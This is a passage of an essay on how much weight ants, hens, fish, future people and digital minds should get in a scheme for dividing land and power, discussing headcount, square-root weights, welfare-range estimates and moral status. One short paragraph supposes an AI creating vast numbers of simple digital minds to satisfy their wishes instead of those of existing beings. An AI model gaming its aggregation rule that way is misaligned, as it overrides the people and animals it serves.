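| Each ant species once | 0.007 per cent | 10,600 square kilometres |
| All ants as one party | 50 per cent | 74.5 million square kilometres |

If humans and ants divided land by headcount, all of humanity would live in an area slightly larger than Manhattan. A majority vote would be worse for humans, because the ants' proxy would win every time. Counting each species once would give ants about 14,000 times as much weight as humans, because ants are a family with about that many known species. Humans would do worse under that rule than under the square-root rule applied to all ants together.

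Leaving out insects and other invertebrates would still give humans less than 1 per cent of the weight. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) estimate that the Earth's population at any recent time has included billions of mammals, trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects and other animals.

Political theorists noticed the same difficulty with future people. Vink (2019) reports in *The open society and its animals* that Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren rejected seats in proportion to numbers because the representatives of future people would vastly outnumber those of the living. Vink thinks their objection needs further argument. If equal representation is right in principle, she writes, it seems we must accept its consequences even when they feel objectionable. She is right that discomfort alone doesn't refute weighting by numbers, particularly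 when the people who feel it would lose power.

The result is absurd partly because of the assumption that ants can use unlimited land. Equal division gives every human and every ant about 75 square centimetres, which is plenty for an ant but useless to a person. If ants instead gained nothing beyond a tenth of the land, the weighted Nash rule would give them that tenth and leave humans with the rest, even though the ants would still have over 99.9999 per cent of the weight. Their proxy would have no reason to ask for more unless extra land led to more ants, as it probably would.

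Many people first respond that an ant matters less than a person because it feels less, or may feel nothing. That is a reason to give each ant less weight, but it doesn't settle whether a group's weight should rise in proportion to its size.

### The square-root rule

Weighting by the square root of the number of beings looks like a natural compromise. Lionel Penrose recommended square-root weights in 1946 for assemblies in which each country has a single representative. If every citizen votes by tossing a coin, the chance that one vote decides the result in a country of n people is about √(2/(πn)). That is 0.08 per cent in a country of a million and 0.04 per cent in a country of four million. A citizen of the larger country is half as likely to decide the national result, so that country's representative should have twice the power in the assembly for citizens of both countries to have equal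 influence.

Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson derived the same rule in *On the Weights of Nations* (2006) by looking for the weights that produce the greatest total benefit. They found that a representative's weight should be proportional to how much the constituents as a whole can expect to gain from getting their way. If 100 people vote independently, the majority outnumbers the minority by about eight on average, and the other votes cancel out. With 10,000 people, the average margin is about 80, so a group 100 times as large has only ten times as much at stake overall.

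Both arguments depend on the members' interests varying independently. Barberà and Jackson also considered countries made up of a few like-minded blocs that grow with the population, and found that the best weights there are proportional to population. A proxy's wards resemble one such bloc. When a parliament votes on whether to ban cages, nearly all of 10,000 caged hens would gain from a ban, so their net interest is close to 10,000. If they were split 5,040 to 4,960, it would be only 80.

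It takes very little agreement to undermine the square root. Suppose each member has an equally strong interest, and the correlation between any two members' interests is ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. The typical size of the group's net interest is then

√(n + ρ × n × (n − 1)).

For a billion hens, the result is about 31,600 if ρ is 0 and about 100 million if ρ is only 0.01. From there on, doubling the number of hens doubles the result. The same applies to humans, who would mostly agree about being confined to an area the size of Manhattan. If both groups have the same small correlation, the ratio of their results is again the ratio of their numbers.

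The square root is easier to defend when a proxy represents beings who often disagree. A single proxy for all wild animals would represent both foxes and hens, and a plan to reduce the number of foxes would help the hens and harm the foxes. Future people might also split fairly evenly over which of two cities should get a museum. But Penrose's argument doesn't support choosing the square root for hens or ants merely because the result looks moderate.

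### Caps and floors

Larger countries get more seats in the European Parliament, but fewer per person, an arrangement called degressive proportionality. Each country gets at least six seats and at most 96. Luxembourg has six, about one for every 110,000 people, while Germany has 96, about one for every 870,000.

One common reason for the floor is that even a small country has several parties that need representation. Hens have no parties, but their representatives might reasonably disagree about what hens need, and someone has to attend the committees. This supports giving any group, however small, a handful of seats, but not a minimum percentage of them.

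A cap needs a different justification, because it takes weight away from beings who exist and have interests. The most practical one is that humans would never accept 61 square kilometres. That's true, but a cap set for that reason limits the ants' weight to what humans will tolerate, so the weight again depends on human power.

A more principled justification is that different beings' claims shouldn't be added together at all. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), the philosopher John Taurek imagined a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. He thought it would be reasonable to toss a coin, because nobody suffers all five deaths. On this view, a billion hens have no stronger claim than one hen in the same position. But most people would save the five in Taurek's case. The view might also protect human interests less than it seems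 to, since one hen's complaint about a lifetime in a cage could be stronger than any single shopper's complaint about the price of eggs.

Another possible justification comes from theories on which the value of a world isn't simply the sum of the welfare in it. Tarsney and Thomas compare two ways to improve a world of ten billion people whose welfare is 1. One raises everybody to 2, and the other creates new people with welfare of 1.5. If welfare is added up, creating new people is better as long as there are enough of them, whereas averaging welfare makes it better to improve the existing lives, however many people could be created.

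Averaging doesn't cap the ants' weight. When the population is fixed, it divides every total by the same number, so giving a billion ants a benefit each still counts a billion times as much as giving one ant that benefit. Averaging makes a difference only when a decision changes how many beings exist. Even then, Tarsney and Thomas show that averaging and summing tend to agree when the background population is large. If N other beings exist in any case, with an average welfare of a, adding n beings with a welfare of w changes the average by roughly n(w − a)/N when N is much larger than n. This change is proportional to n, as the change in a sum would be. They argue that the background population, which includes animals and past generations, is at least substantially larger than the present human population.

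Someone unsure whether numbers should count could divide the weight between the two views. If a quarter of the total follows headcount and three quarters is split equally between humans and ants as groups, humans get at least 37.5 per cent however many ants there are. This caps the ants' share because of doubt about whether numbers count, rather than humans' fear of losing, though the cap still depends on who sets the one-quarter figure.

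Designers could also leave the weights alone and protect humans through the disagreement point. If humans would keep half the land if no deal were reached, the ants' weight applies only to the other half. Unlike a cap on the ants' weight, this guarantees humans half the land however many other groups take part. Separate caps for ants, termites and beetles could still leave humans with very little.

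### Making more beings

Weighting by number of beings gives everyone a reason to change how many there are. If a billion hens and 8.2 billion humans each count once, killing half the hens reduces the hens' share from 10.9 to 5.7 per cent and increases the humans' share. Animal advocates would have a reason to breed more hens, even if the hens' lives weren't especially good.

Whoever controls the proxy also gains from a larger count. Under the original United States Constitution, three fifths of a state's enslaved people counted toward its seats in the House of Representatives. Enslaved people couldn't vote, so the extra seats strengthened the states that enslaved them, and counting them in full would have given those states even more seats.

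Digital minds make the problem much more serious. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that such minds could reproduce by copying, as fast as someone could supply the computers to run them. If a single program doubled its numbers every hour, its copies would outnumber humanity in 33 hours. Under headcount, they would then have more than half the total weight, and if they were loyal to an owner, the owner would control that weight.

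One remedy is for copies to share the original's weight, which keeps the total fixed, just as splitting one proxy's exponent between two does. An owner then can't gain votes by copying a mind. But sharing weight gives the copies little protection from mistreatment, because each of a million copies would have only a millionth of the original's weight, even though it could suffer as much as the original. It also differs from how we treat human children, whose weight isn't taken from their parents.

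Moret proposes a different safeguard, in which the AI always acts on the extrapolated wishes of the beings that exist at that moment. If its action creates new beings, they count only from the next decision onward. He contrasts this with a rule to satisfy whoever will exist after the AI has acted. Under that rule, the AI could create enormous numbers of digital minds with very simple wishes and satisfy those, while ignoring the existing humans and animals. Moret expects that under his proposal, existing beings would foresee such an outcome and prevent it, since their extrapolated wishes would take account of how the scheme works.

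That stops the AI from exploiting the loophole, but not a faction within the base. Suppose the majority decides, and 51 of 100 members are programs that want more allies. They can vote to copy themselves a thousand times, and the other 49 will never win a vote again, even though everyone who existed at the time had a say. The Nash rule protects the 49 better, because nobody has to accept a plan that leaves them worse off than no agreement. How well Moret's safeguard works therefore depends on the aggregation rule used with it.

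It also works less well for animals. Ant queens lay eggs regardless of what anyone decides, so the ants' weight would grow unless the AI managed their birth rate. Counting every group on a fixed date would remove the incentive to breed or kill, but anyone born later would have no weight.

Giving newcomers a guarantee of resources may be better than giving them weight. A company that wanted to create a million digital minds would first have to set aside enough computing power and money for each to live decently. The minds would own these resources whether or not anyone struck a deal with them. Making copies would then cost the company money without gaining it any votes. The minds would still have no say over anything beyond what they owned, which would be hard to defend if they turned out to be as capable as the people who made them.

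### What counts as one being

Weighting by headcount also requires agreement on what counts as one being. Beekeepers manage roughly 100 million hives worldwide. If each hive counts as one being, honeybees would have 1.2 per cent of the weight in a scheme with 8.2 billion humans. If each bee counts and a hive holds 30,000, they would have 99.7 per cent. A bee has its own brain, which favours counting bees, but a worker bee can't survive for long or reproduce in the usual way outside the colony. The weight of fish also depends on when in life they start to count. A cod can lay several million eggs in a season, and if every larva counts from the moment it hatches, cod would gain and lose most of their weight every year.

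Programs are even harder to count. Two computers might run the same mind, step for step, with identical experiences. Some people would count two beings, and others would count one being in two places. A saved copy that nobody is running presumably doesn't count, but its owner could start it the day before a vote to raise the count.

The number of future people depends on the decisions in which they would have a say. Tarsney and Thomas cite an estimate by Bostrom that a civilisation that settled the stars could support at least 10³² human lives of a century each. If all of them counted now, the living would have less than one part in 10²² of the weight. But if humanity dies out next year, there will be no future people. A rule that counted only those who would exist under each option would therefore give future people no weight against extinction, so their number has to be estimated before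 the choice is made.

Two ways of turning an uncertain count into a weight give very different results. Suppose a decision has a 1 per cent chance of affecting a trillion aliens and otherwise affects none. Their expected number is ten billion, so a headcount based on expected numbers gives them 55 per cent of the weight against 8.2 billion humans. The other method works out their share in each case and averages the shares, weighted by probability. They would have about 99 per cent of the weight in the first case and none in the second, which averages to about 1 per cent.

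Averaging the shares means that no group's weight can exceed the probability that the group exists, so a far-fetched hypothesis about enormous numbers can't dominate the result. But it underweights the aliens if they turn out to be real, because a trillion of them would then have a hundredth of the weight. Tarsney and Thomas also mention that there may be infinitely many inhabited worlds. Counting everyone would then give any finite group a share of zero, so a workable scheme has to leave out beings that its decisions can't affect.

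### Seats for nature, animals and future people

Political theorists have proposed representatives for many of these beings, but hardly any of the proposals set the number of representatives by counting the beings. The American law professor Christopher Stone, in *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), wanted guardians to be able to sue on behalf of forests, rivers and other natural objects. These guardians don't need a weight, because a judge decides the case. Their number matters once they sit in a legislature and vote.

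Andrew Dobson proposed that future people should have representatives in parliament. A proxy electorate would choose them, drawn from people who campaign for environmental sustainability, since a random sample of citizens might favour the present. As Vink describes it, the proposal covers who should elect these representatives but not how many there should be. Alasdair Cochrane argued in *Sentientist Politics* (2018) for legislators whose only task is to represent animals. The main reason for having them is that ordinary politicians answer only to human voters, and this supports having two such legislators as well as it supports having 200.

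Kristian Skagen Ekeli suggested reserving 5 per cent of the seats in parliament for representatives of future people, before he proposed letting a minority of members delay laws. In Vink's account, he thought the exact figure mattered less than having somebody in the debate to supply proposals, information and arguments about future people's interests.

If that is the purpose, 5 per cent may be more than enough, since one member can make an argument as well as 30 can. But such a small share works only if the other members are willing to listen. Five members out of 100 can lose every vote even if they make the better argument each time, unless two large parties are evenly matched and need their support.

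Vink rejects the 5 per cent as arbitrary and asks why the figure shouldn't be 50. She wants an arrangement in which consideration for animals doesn't depend on human goodwill and human citizens keep a proper say. Human representatives could ignore animals' trustees who held only 5 per cent of the seats, but trustees with 60 or 80 per cent could ignore the humans. An even split would be just as arbitrary, and would let the trustees help decide matters such as the retirement age, on which animals have no views to represent. If the trustees could vote only on questions that affect animals, someone would have to decide which questions those are, and she doubts that parliament or the trustees could do this impartially. Courts might manage it, but she thinks that ruling on such political matters would be hard to reconcile with the separation of powers and could damage their reputation for impartiality.

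She also objects in principle to allotting seats in proportion to numbers. In her view, animals' interests are worth no less than humans', but humans' political input is worth more because they also bring considered opinions, long-term plans and the ability to keep a state running. That may justify giving humans more say over the constitution, but it's less convincing for the division of land, where need matters most. Young children don't contribute political opinions either, yet the United States counts them in full when it allots House seats by population.

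Vink concludes that any division of power between humans and animals would be arbitrary and would sacrifice one of her aims, so she doubts that political institutions alone can secure the consideration that animals are due. But democracies already use numbers that nobody can derive from principle, such as a voting age of 18 or Luxembourg's six seats in the European Parliament. Her objections rule out some figures, including any close to what ants would get in proportion to their numbers. They don't show that giving animals 5 per cent of seats is worse than giving them none, as legislatures do now.

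## Weight by sentience, welfare capacity and moral status

A headcount gives a hen the same weight as a person. Most people would give the hen less, but for different reasons. Some doubt that hens feel anything. Others accept that hens feel but think they feel less than we do. Still others think a hen's pain matters less than a person's even when it is just as bad. The first reason lowers the hen's probability of sentience, the second its welfare capacity, and the third its moral status. Designers who confuse these three can easily discount a hen twice for the same reason.

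### Sentience, range and status

A being's probability of sentience is the chance that it has experiences that feel good or bad to it. Its welfare range is the distance between the best and the worst it can feel at any one time, usually given as a fraction of a human's. Its moral status is how much its interests count for their own sake, apart from how large those interests are.

Suppose a program has a 1% chance of feeling anything, but would feel as intensely as a person if it did, and an insect certainly feels, but its best and worst moments are a hundredth as intense as ours. Multiplying the probability of sentience by the welfare range gives 0.01 for both. But relieving the insect's pain would certainly do a little good, while treating the program better would probably do no good, with a small chance of doing a great deal.

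Moral status can differ even when the probability of sentience and the welfare range are the same. Suppose a man and a dog have equally painful toothaches, nobody doubts that either feels pain, and there is only one dose of painkiller. Someone might give it to the man because the pain would also keep him from work, so he has more at stake. Someone who would give it to him even if only the pain were at stake thinks he has higher moral status.

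With each human scoring 1 on all three, a group's weight is

number of beings × probability of sentience × welfare range × moral status.

The result of the Nash rule doesn't depend on the scale of each party's utilities, so welfare range can affect it only through the exponent. But in a weighted sum of utilities on a common scale, a hen's narrow range already makes her gains small, so including the range in her coefficient would count it twice.

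Lifespan can cause the same mistake. *Welfare Range Estimates* (2023), by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, defines an animal's capacity for welfare as its welfare range multiplied by its lifespan. An animal with half a human's range that lives for ten years has a sixteenth of the capacity of a human who lives for 80. That figure is useful for comparing whole lives, but designers who count the hens alive at one time shouldn't multiply by lifespan, because a flock kept at a thousand has a thousand hens' worth of experience every year, however often the farmer replaces them.

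Governments that want to include animals in policy evaluations face similar choices. Dusel and Wieck reviewed the methods in 2025 and drew up a step-by-step checklist of the options and the moral assumptions behind them.

### Estimating a welfare range

Nobody can directly measure how intense a hen's pain is. According to the website for *Weighing Animal Welfare*, a 2024 book edited by the philosopher Bob Fischer, there is no accepted method for comparing welfare across species. The book grew out of Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project, which estimated welfare ranges for 11 farmed species.

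The project assumes hedonism, the view that only good and bad experiences make a life go well or badly. Such experiences may have evolved to tell an animal what is good or bad for it, let it compare very different options, or help it learn. The team therefore searched the scientific literature for more than 100 traits that might indicate richer emotions or more complex thought and decisions. One is reversal learning, the ability to switch to a different behavior when the old one stops bringing a reward.

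Duffy, in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, explains how the team turned this evidence into numbers:

1. Reviewers judged whether each species had each trait, and the team translated each judgement into a range of probabilities. "Lean yes", for example, meant between 50 and 75 per cent.
2. A computer used these probabilities to simulate each species 10,000 times, with a different set of traits each time.
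3. It added up the traits in each simulation, counting those the team trusted most five times as heavily as the rest, and compared the result with that of a human who had every trait.
4. Eight models made this comparison in different ways. A hen with half the human total would score 0.5 in a model that used the totals directly, but 0.125 in one that cubed them first.
5. The team adjusted for how fast each species can see a light flicker, which might indicate how much it experiences in a second. It gave this a 28 per cent chance of mattering.
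6. It multiplied each result by the probability that the species is sentient.
7. It combined the eight models with a ninth, based only on the number of neurons, and gave all nine equal weight.

The table shows some of Rethink Priorities' published welfare ranges, as fractions of a human's, with Duffy's mean probabilities of sentience. The zeros are rounded.

| Animal | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Probability of sentience |
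|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 | 0.93 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.88 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 0.45 |
| Bees | 0 | 0.071 | 0.461 | 0.47 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 | 0.45 |
| Black soldier flies | 0 | 0.013 | 0.196 | 0.29 |
| Silkworms | 0 | 0.002 | 0.073 | 0.08 |

The ranges already include the probability of sentience, so multiplying by it again would count it twice. This would lower the chickens' median only slightly, from 0.332 to 0.29, but would cut the silkworms' weight by more than 90%.

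Dividing each species' mean range by its mean probability of sentience roughly removes the sentience discount. This gives about 0.37 for chickens and 0.39 for carp, so nearly all of the difference between the two species comes from doubt about whether carp feel, rather than from the estimate of how much they would feel. Part of that doubt comes from the starting probability used in the calculation. The team had no earlier estimate for carp or salmon, so it used the one for crabs. If it had used the one for chickens, carp would probably have ended up with about as much weight as chickens.

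The book keeps the basic method, but its means differ from those in Duffy's calculation. They are lower for pigs (about 0.44 instead of 0.48) and higher for chickens (0.40 instead of 0.33), carp (0.24 instead of 0.18) and black soldier flies (0.07 instead of 0.04).

### Objections to the estimates

The weakest step is inferring how intensely an animal feels from its traits. An animal that can learn more or make more complicated choices doesn't necessarily feel more pain. A person in a dentist's chair knows that the drilling will soon stop, while a hen with a broken bone may have no such comfort. One of the eight models assumes that simpler minds are less able to dampen pain in this way, and this model is part of the reason the top of the pigs' interval is above 1.

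The method also records each trait as present or absent, although many come in degrees. Rethink Priorities accepts this criticism but does not see how to compare a human's care for her children with a hen's care for her chicks without introducing a bias towards humans.

Gaps in the evidence can distort the results in both directions. *The Welfare Range Table*, the project's summary of the literature, reports many unknowns and little evidence that any species lacks a given trait. The calculation treats unknown traits as absent, which lowers the estimates for animals that few people have studied. But if scientists seldom look for traits they expect not to find, or seldom publish negative results, the estimates for well-studied animals will be too high. Many of the least-known traits are emotional, and these matter most to a hedonist.

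Rethink Priorities finds some of its own results implausible, such as bees having a wider welfare range than salmon. It kept that result because the intervals overlap a great deal, it worries about its own bias towards vertebrates, and it knew no principled way to change the scores. This shows that nothing outside the method can confirm or correct it.

Rejecting hedonism would lower the animals' figures too. If friendship, knowledge or achievement also makes a life go well, humans probably have more to gain and lose than the estimates reflect. Rethink Priorities thinks this could reduce the figures by about two thirds but not much more, since pleasure and pain matter a great deal on most other theories too.

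The project's researchers call their numbers placeholders and are more confident in rougher claims. Assuming hedonism and sentience, they are 65 per cent confident that the vertebrates they studied have welfare ranges within a factor of ten of a human's. Fischer writes in *New Open Access Book* that the estimates are more modest than moral weights. Under hedonism, they compare only how intense feelings can be, and treating them as moral weights requires further controversial assumptions. He still concludes that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than ours.

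### Neuron counts

A simpler method is to count neurons. A chicken has about 0.24% as many neurons as a human, so roughly 410 chickens would equal one person by this measure. The measure is natural if feeling increases with the amount of brain that produces it. It also avoids arguments about how reversal learning relates to pain.

The bottom of the chickens' interval comes from the neuron model. Without it, Duffy gives a 5th percentile of 0.086 instead of 0.002, while the median only rises from 0.327 to 0.368. (Her figures differ slightly from those Rethink Priorities published because simulation results vary between runs.) The interval therefore combines eight models that mostly put a chicken between 0.1 and 0.9 of a human with one that puts it at 0.0025. Giving the neuron model half the total weight, instead of a ninth, would lower the mean from about 0.33 to about 0.19.

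There are good reasons not to weight beings by neuron count. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons and a human about 86 billion, so each elephant would count as about three people. Most of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement, so a defender of the measure might count only neurons in the cortex. One human would then equal about 2,875 mice, according to figures Tarsney and Thomas use. But a hen has no cortex of the mammalian kind, so someone would have to decide which part of her brain to count instead.

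Weighting beings by the number of neurons in their cortex would also rank people. In 1997, Bente Pakkenberg and Hans Jørgen Gundersen found that men have on average about 16 per cent more of these neurons than women. Hardly anyone thinks that men therefore feel more pain, or that their pain counts for more. Someone could use the measure only to compare species, but would then need to explain why extra neurons increase feeling across species but not among humans.

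### The hens' weight

About eight billion laying hens are alive at any time, along with some 19 billion other chickens, most of them raised for meat. At the median range of 0.332, the laying hens count for as much as 2.66 billion humans. Against 8.2 billion actual humans, that gives their proxy

2.66 / (2.66 + 8.2) = 24 per cent of the weight.

The table shows how this changes across the published interval, with the hens' status equal to ours.

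| Welfare range | Weight of 8 billion laying hens | Weight of all 27 billion chickens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (5th percentile) | 0.2 per cent | 0.7 per cent |
| 0.086 (5th percentile without neuron counts) | 8 per cent | 22 per cent |
| 0.332 (median) | 24 per cent | 52 per cent |
| 0.869 (95th percentile) | 46 per cent | 74 per cent |
| 1 (headcount) | 49 per cent | 77 per cent |

The 20 per cent in earlier examples corresponds to a welfare range of about 0.26 for laying hens, which is well inside the interval. But the interval allows weights from negligible to nearly half. A designer who accepts these estimates can rule out a weight of zero, but has little basis for insisting on 20 per cent instead of 10 or 35. If someone who rejects hedonism reduced the median by two thirds, laying hens would get 10 per cent.

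The choice of weight matters even more for fish. 80,000 Hours' *Factory farming* estimates that about 120 to 210 billion vertebrates are alive in farms at any time. If 100 billion of them are fish, and each has the median welfare range for carp, they count for as much as 8.9 billion humans, slightly more than everyone alive. With the mean instead of the median, they count for 17.5 billion. A designer who wants the expected total should use the mean, because it takes full account of the smaller chance that fish feel a great deal. For chickens the mean and the median are almost the same, so a designer who had only weighted chickens might not notice that the choice matters.

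Even when animals are weighted by welfare range, very small ones can outweigh all the rest because there are so many of them. If each of the world's 20 quadrillion ants had a silkworm's welfare range of 0.002, with a human's set at 1, and land were divided between humans and ants by total weight, humans would get an area about the size of Belgium. If weights were proportional to neuron counts instead, ants, with a quarter of a million neurons each, would still outweigh humans by about seven to one.

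### Equal and graded status

All these figures depend on the assumption that equal amounts of welfare count equally. Peter Singer defended this assumption in *Animal Liberation* (1975) and *Practical Ethics* (1979) as the equal consideration of interests. A slap that would make a baby cry may hardly bother a horse, so Singer doesn't treat the two slaps as equally bad. But some harder blow must hurt the horse as much as the slap hurts the baby, and he thinks inflicting that blow without good reason would be just as wrong. His principle also doesn't make every death equally bad, because a person may lose plans and hopes that a hen never had.

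Shelly Kagan disagrees in *How to Count Animals, more or less* (2019). In his view, beings with more sophisticated minds have higher moral status, so the same amount of welfare counts for more in a person than in a dog, and for more in a dog than in a fish. He gives no table of figures. If a hen's status were a tenth of a human's, eight billion laying hens would have 3 per cent of the weight instead of 24.

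One of Kagan's arguments starts from the common view that, in fairness, help should go first to whoever is worse off. Even the happiest mouse's life probably contains far less of value than an ordinary human's. If mice had the same claim to equality as people, we would therefore owe them enormous transfers, perhaps until they were as well off as we are. Kagan finds this absurd and concludes that mice have a weaker claim to equality than people do.

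Someone could also avoid that conclusion by holding that fairness requires only that each animal live well for its kind, or by giving up the priority for the worse off and adding up welfare, as many utilitarians do. The argument has little force against the Nash rule, which doesn't try to make the parties equally well off.

Grading moral status by mental capacity would rank humans as well as animals. Some people have severe intellectual disabilities, and newborn babies can do less than many adult pigs. If a pig's status is lower because of what it can't do, the same reasoning seems to lower the status of these humans. Tarsney and Thomas find it hard to imagine a plausible principle that gives animals less weight without doing the same to some humans.

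Kagan has two main replies. He argues that a usable moral system needs a few broad levels of status instead of a continuous scale, so ordinary differences between adults don't affect their status. He also gives some extra status to beings that could have been persons. A human whose brain was damaged before birth would have grown up with a person's abilities if things had gone differently, but a hen would not.

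The first reply protects most adults, but not people whose abilities fall far below the level. The second protects more of these people, but it makes a being's status depend on a life it never had, and it's hard to see why that life should make its pain matter more. The second reply also may not protect people whose disability is genetic, if different genes would have meant a different person.

Basing status on species membership instead would protect every human, but it would give a being from another planet with our abilities and feelings a lower status only because of its ancestry. People may be loyal to their own species, as they are to their families. But a designer choosing weights for everybody is more like a judge, and we don't accept loyalty as a reason for a judge's decision.

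In their paper on digital minds, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom distinguish two ways a program could have a stronger claim than a person. It might gain much more welfare from the same resources, or it might have a higher moral status. If moral status rises with mental capacity, the principle that ranks humans above hens could one day rank more capable minds above humans.

Rethink Priorities considers graded moral status very hard to defend, but accepts that anyone who believes in it should reduce the project's estimates by some factor. That reduction can count the same trait twice, because many of the traits behind the estimates are cognitive. If a hen scores 0.332 partly because she can't plan ahead, a designer who then halves her status for the same reason has penalized her twice for one inability.

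Designers who are unsure which of the two views is right can still give hens much more weight than the lower view does. Suppose they think a hen's status is equally likely to be 1 or 0.1, with a human's fixed at 1 on both views. Her expected status is then 0.55, and eight billion laying hens get 15 per cent of the weight. The hens' share would fall below 5 per cent only if the designers were more than 90 per cent sure of the lower figure.

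### Discounting for doubt about sentience

Unlike welfare range and moral status, the probability of sentience describes our knowledge rather than the animal. A crab either feels pain or doesn't, so Duffy's median probability of 0.31 for crabs is not a degree of sentience.

Suppose land is being divided between humans and a population of crabs, and the crabs deserve as much weight as the humans if they can feel and none if they can't. If there is a 30 per cent chance that they can, the usual discount reduces their weight from 1 to 0.3, while the humans keep a weight of 1. The weighted Nash rule then gives the crabs 0.3/1.3, or 23 per cent, of the land. That is too little if they can feel, because they should get half, and too much if they can't, because they get nothing from the land.

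Giving the crabs 23 per cent may still be the best choice if the division has to be final. The Nash rule maximises a weighted sum of logarithms, and the crabs' term belongs in that sum only if they can feel. Its expected value is therefore 0.3 times what it would be if they certainly could, and maximising the expected total gives them 23 per cent. Similarly, a gambler who has to bet before the race may spread his money over several horses.

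The answer also depends on what the designers hold constant. If they want the total weight to be the same whether or not crabs feel, they should average the two correct shares, half if crabs feel and nothing if they don't, weighted by probability. This gives 15 per cent. The two methods differed far more in the earlier example of a trillion aliens who probably didn't exist.

A fixed discount is harder to defend when the division can change later. Suppose a conclusive test for feeling in crabs would cost almost nothing. The crabs now have 23 per cent of the land and the humans 77. If the test showed that crabs feel, they would get half the land. If it showed that they don't, they would lose their land, which did them no good. A proxy who cares about crabs rather than the size of its own estate should therefore want the test. The humans should want it too, because it would raise their expected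 share to 85 per cent. If the designers had averaged the shares instead, the humans would already have 85 per cent and much less reason to pay for the research.

Evidence about sentience arrives slowly, and someone has to decide how much each finding should change the weight. Duffy starts with earlier estimates of the probability of sentience and revises them by comparing an animal's behaviour with what humans can do unconsciously. She dampens the effect of this evidence with an exponent of a quarter, but calls that choice somewhat arbitrary and says that a half or a sixth would be equally justified. In a scheme for dividing land, each party would prefer the exponent that favoured its own interests.

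Some decisions also can't be corrected by later revision. People can take back a field they set aside for crabs, but they can't undo 20 years of boiling crabs alive. This is a reason to guard first against irreversible harms while the evidence is poor, and to leave the division of ordinary benefits until more is known.

### Thresholds

Some philosophers use the probability of sentience to decide whether a being gets any consideration, not how much it gets. Moret admits beings that have a non-negligible chance of being sentient, a rule that follows a 2018 paper by the philosopher Jeff Sebo. Moret reasons that some chance of harm is worse than none, so risking harm to such a being is wrong, all else being equal.

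All else is seldom equal when parties divide a fixed amount of land, because whatever one proxy gains, someone else loses. Moret's reason also supports a discount just as well as a threshold, because a 90 per cent chance of harm is worse than a 1 per cent chance. It shows that a crab should get some consideration, but leaves open whether doubt should affect how much.

Sebo and Robert Long argued in *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* that a one-in-a-thousand chance of sentience is enough to require some moral consideration. Sebo's *The Moral Circle* (2025) develops the general case, covering insects and AI systems as well as more familiar animals. Neither work claims that every being above the threshold should count fully, and a bargaining scheme that counted them fully would give very odd results. A billion copies of a program with a one-in-a-thousand chance of feeling as much as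 a human would have 11 per cent of the total weight in a bargain with eight billion humans. If new evidence lowered that chance to one in 1,100, they would have none. If their weight were instead multiplied by the chance, they would have about 0.01 per cent in both cases.

Jonathan Birch mostly avoids numbers. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), he calls an animal a sentience candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore. People then have a duty to discuss precautions, which should be proportionate to the risk. He would have panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, judge what is proportionate. He doubts that scientists can attach meaningful probabilities to sentience in crabs or insects. The wide range of Duffy's estimates for crabs, from 0.08 to 0.85, gives some support to Birch's view.

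British law has already worked this way. In 2021, Birch led a review that judged octopuses, crabs and their relatives against eight criteria, such as whether an animal tends its wounds and whether it will give up other benefits to avoid harm. Parliament then included these animals in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, without anyone having to decide how much a crab is worth relative to a person. The Act requires a committee to consider how policy affects sentient animals.

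A bargaining rule does need a number, but that number need not decide everything. Designers could include cheap precautions, such as stunning crabs before cooking them, in the disagreement point, so that crabs would get them whatever their proxy's weight. The threshold would determine which beings get these guarantees. The weight would apply only to what is left to bargain over, and designers could discount it for doubt and revise it as evidence came in. A wrong estimate of the probability that crabs are sentient would then do much less harm, because the worst harms would no longer depend on it.

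This arrangement seems especially useful for digital minds, whose probability of sentience is even harder to estimate than a crab's. A crab that guards a wound did not learn to do so from descriptions of pain, but a language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels any. Birch calls this the gaming problem. In *AI Consciousness: A Centrist Manifesto* (2025), he warns that many people will wrongly believe their chatbot is conscious, and that a conscious system might be so unlike us that we would fail to recognise it.

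Early in 2026, Rethink Priorities published the first results of its Digital Consciousness Model, which assesses evidence about AI systems under several competing theories of consciousness. The evidence counted against consciousness in 2024 language models, but not decisively, and much less strongly than it did for simpler programs. Such an inconclusive result could justify almost any small probability of consciousness, and if an AI system has a billion copies, a small change in that probability can greatly change their combined weight.

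Companies can already take precautions without settling whether their AI models have welfare. In August 2025, Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, as an easy precaution in case they do. Giving a program weight in a scheme of government raises a different problem, because a company can train the program to profess or deny feelings and so influence the evidence about its own product. If that evidence also set the program's weight, the company would have a reason to train it to profess feelings.

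## Weight by what is at stake, and trading across decisions

A weight based on numbers or on welfare range stays the same whatever the parties are deciding. A proxy with 24 per cent of the votes has the same share when parliament votes on the retirement age as when it votes on cages. Vink saw this as a reason to doubt the whole arrangement. Designers could avoid it by varying the proxy's weight between decisions.

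In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. A person's stake is the difference the decision makes to their interests, so feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough to have one. If the principle covers hens, their proxy would have many votes on cages but none on the retirement age, which doesn't affect them.

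### How stakes differ from capacity

There is roughly one laying hen for every person alive, so imagine 1,000 people and 1,000 hens voting on whether to ban cages. Let a human's welfare range be 1 and a hen's 0.332, the median estimate. Higher egg prices would lower each person's welfare by 0.001, and leaving the cage would raise each hen's welfare by 0.1.

If votes are allocated by capacity, the people have 1,000 votes and the hens have 332, so the cages stay. Allocating votes by stakes gives the people 1 vote and the hens 100, so parliament bans the cages. In a vote on the retirement age, the hens would still have 332 votes under the capacity rule but none under the stakes rule.

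Weighting by stakes doesn't remove the need to estimate welfare ranges. A hen can't gain more at any moment than her range allows, so anyone who doubts that a hen feels much will also doubt the figure of 0.1.

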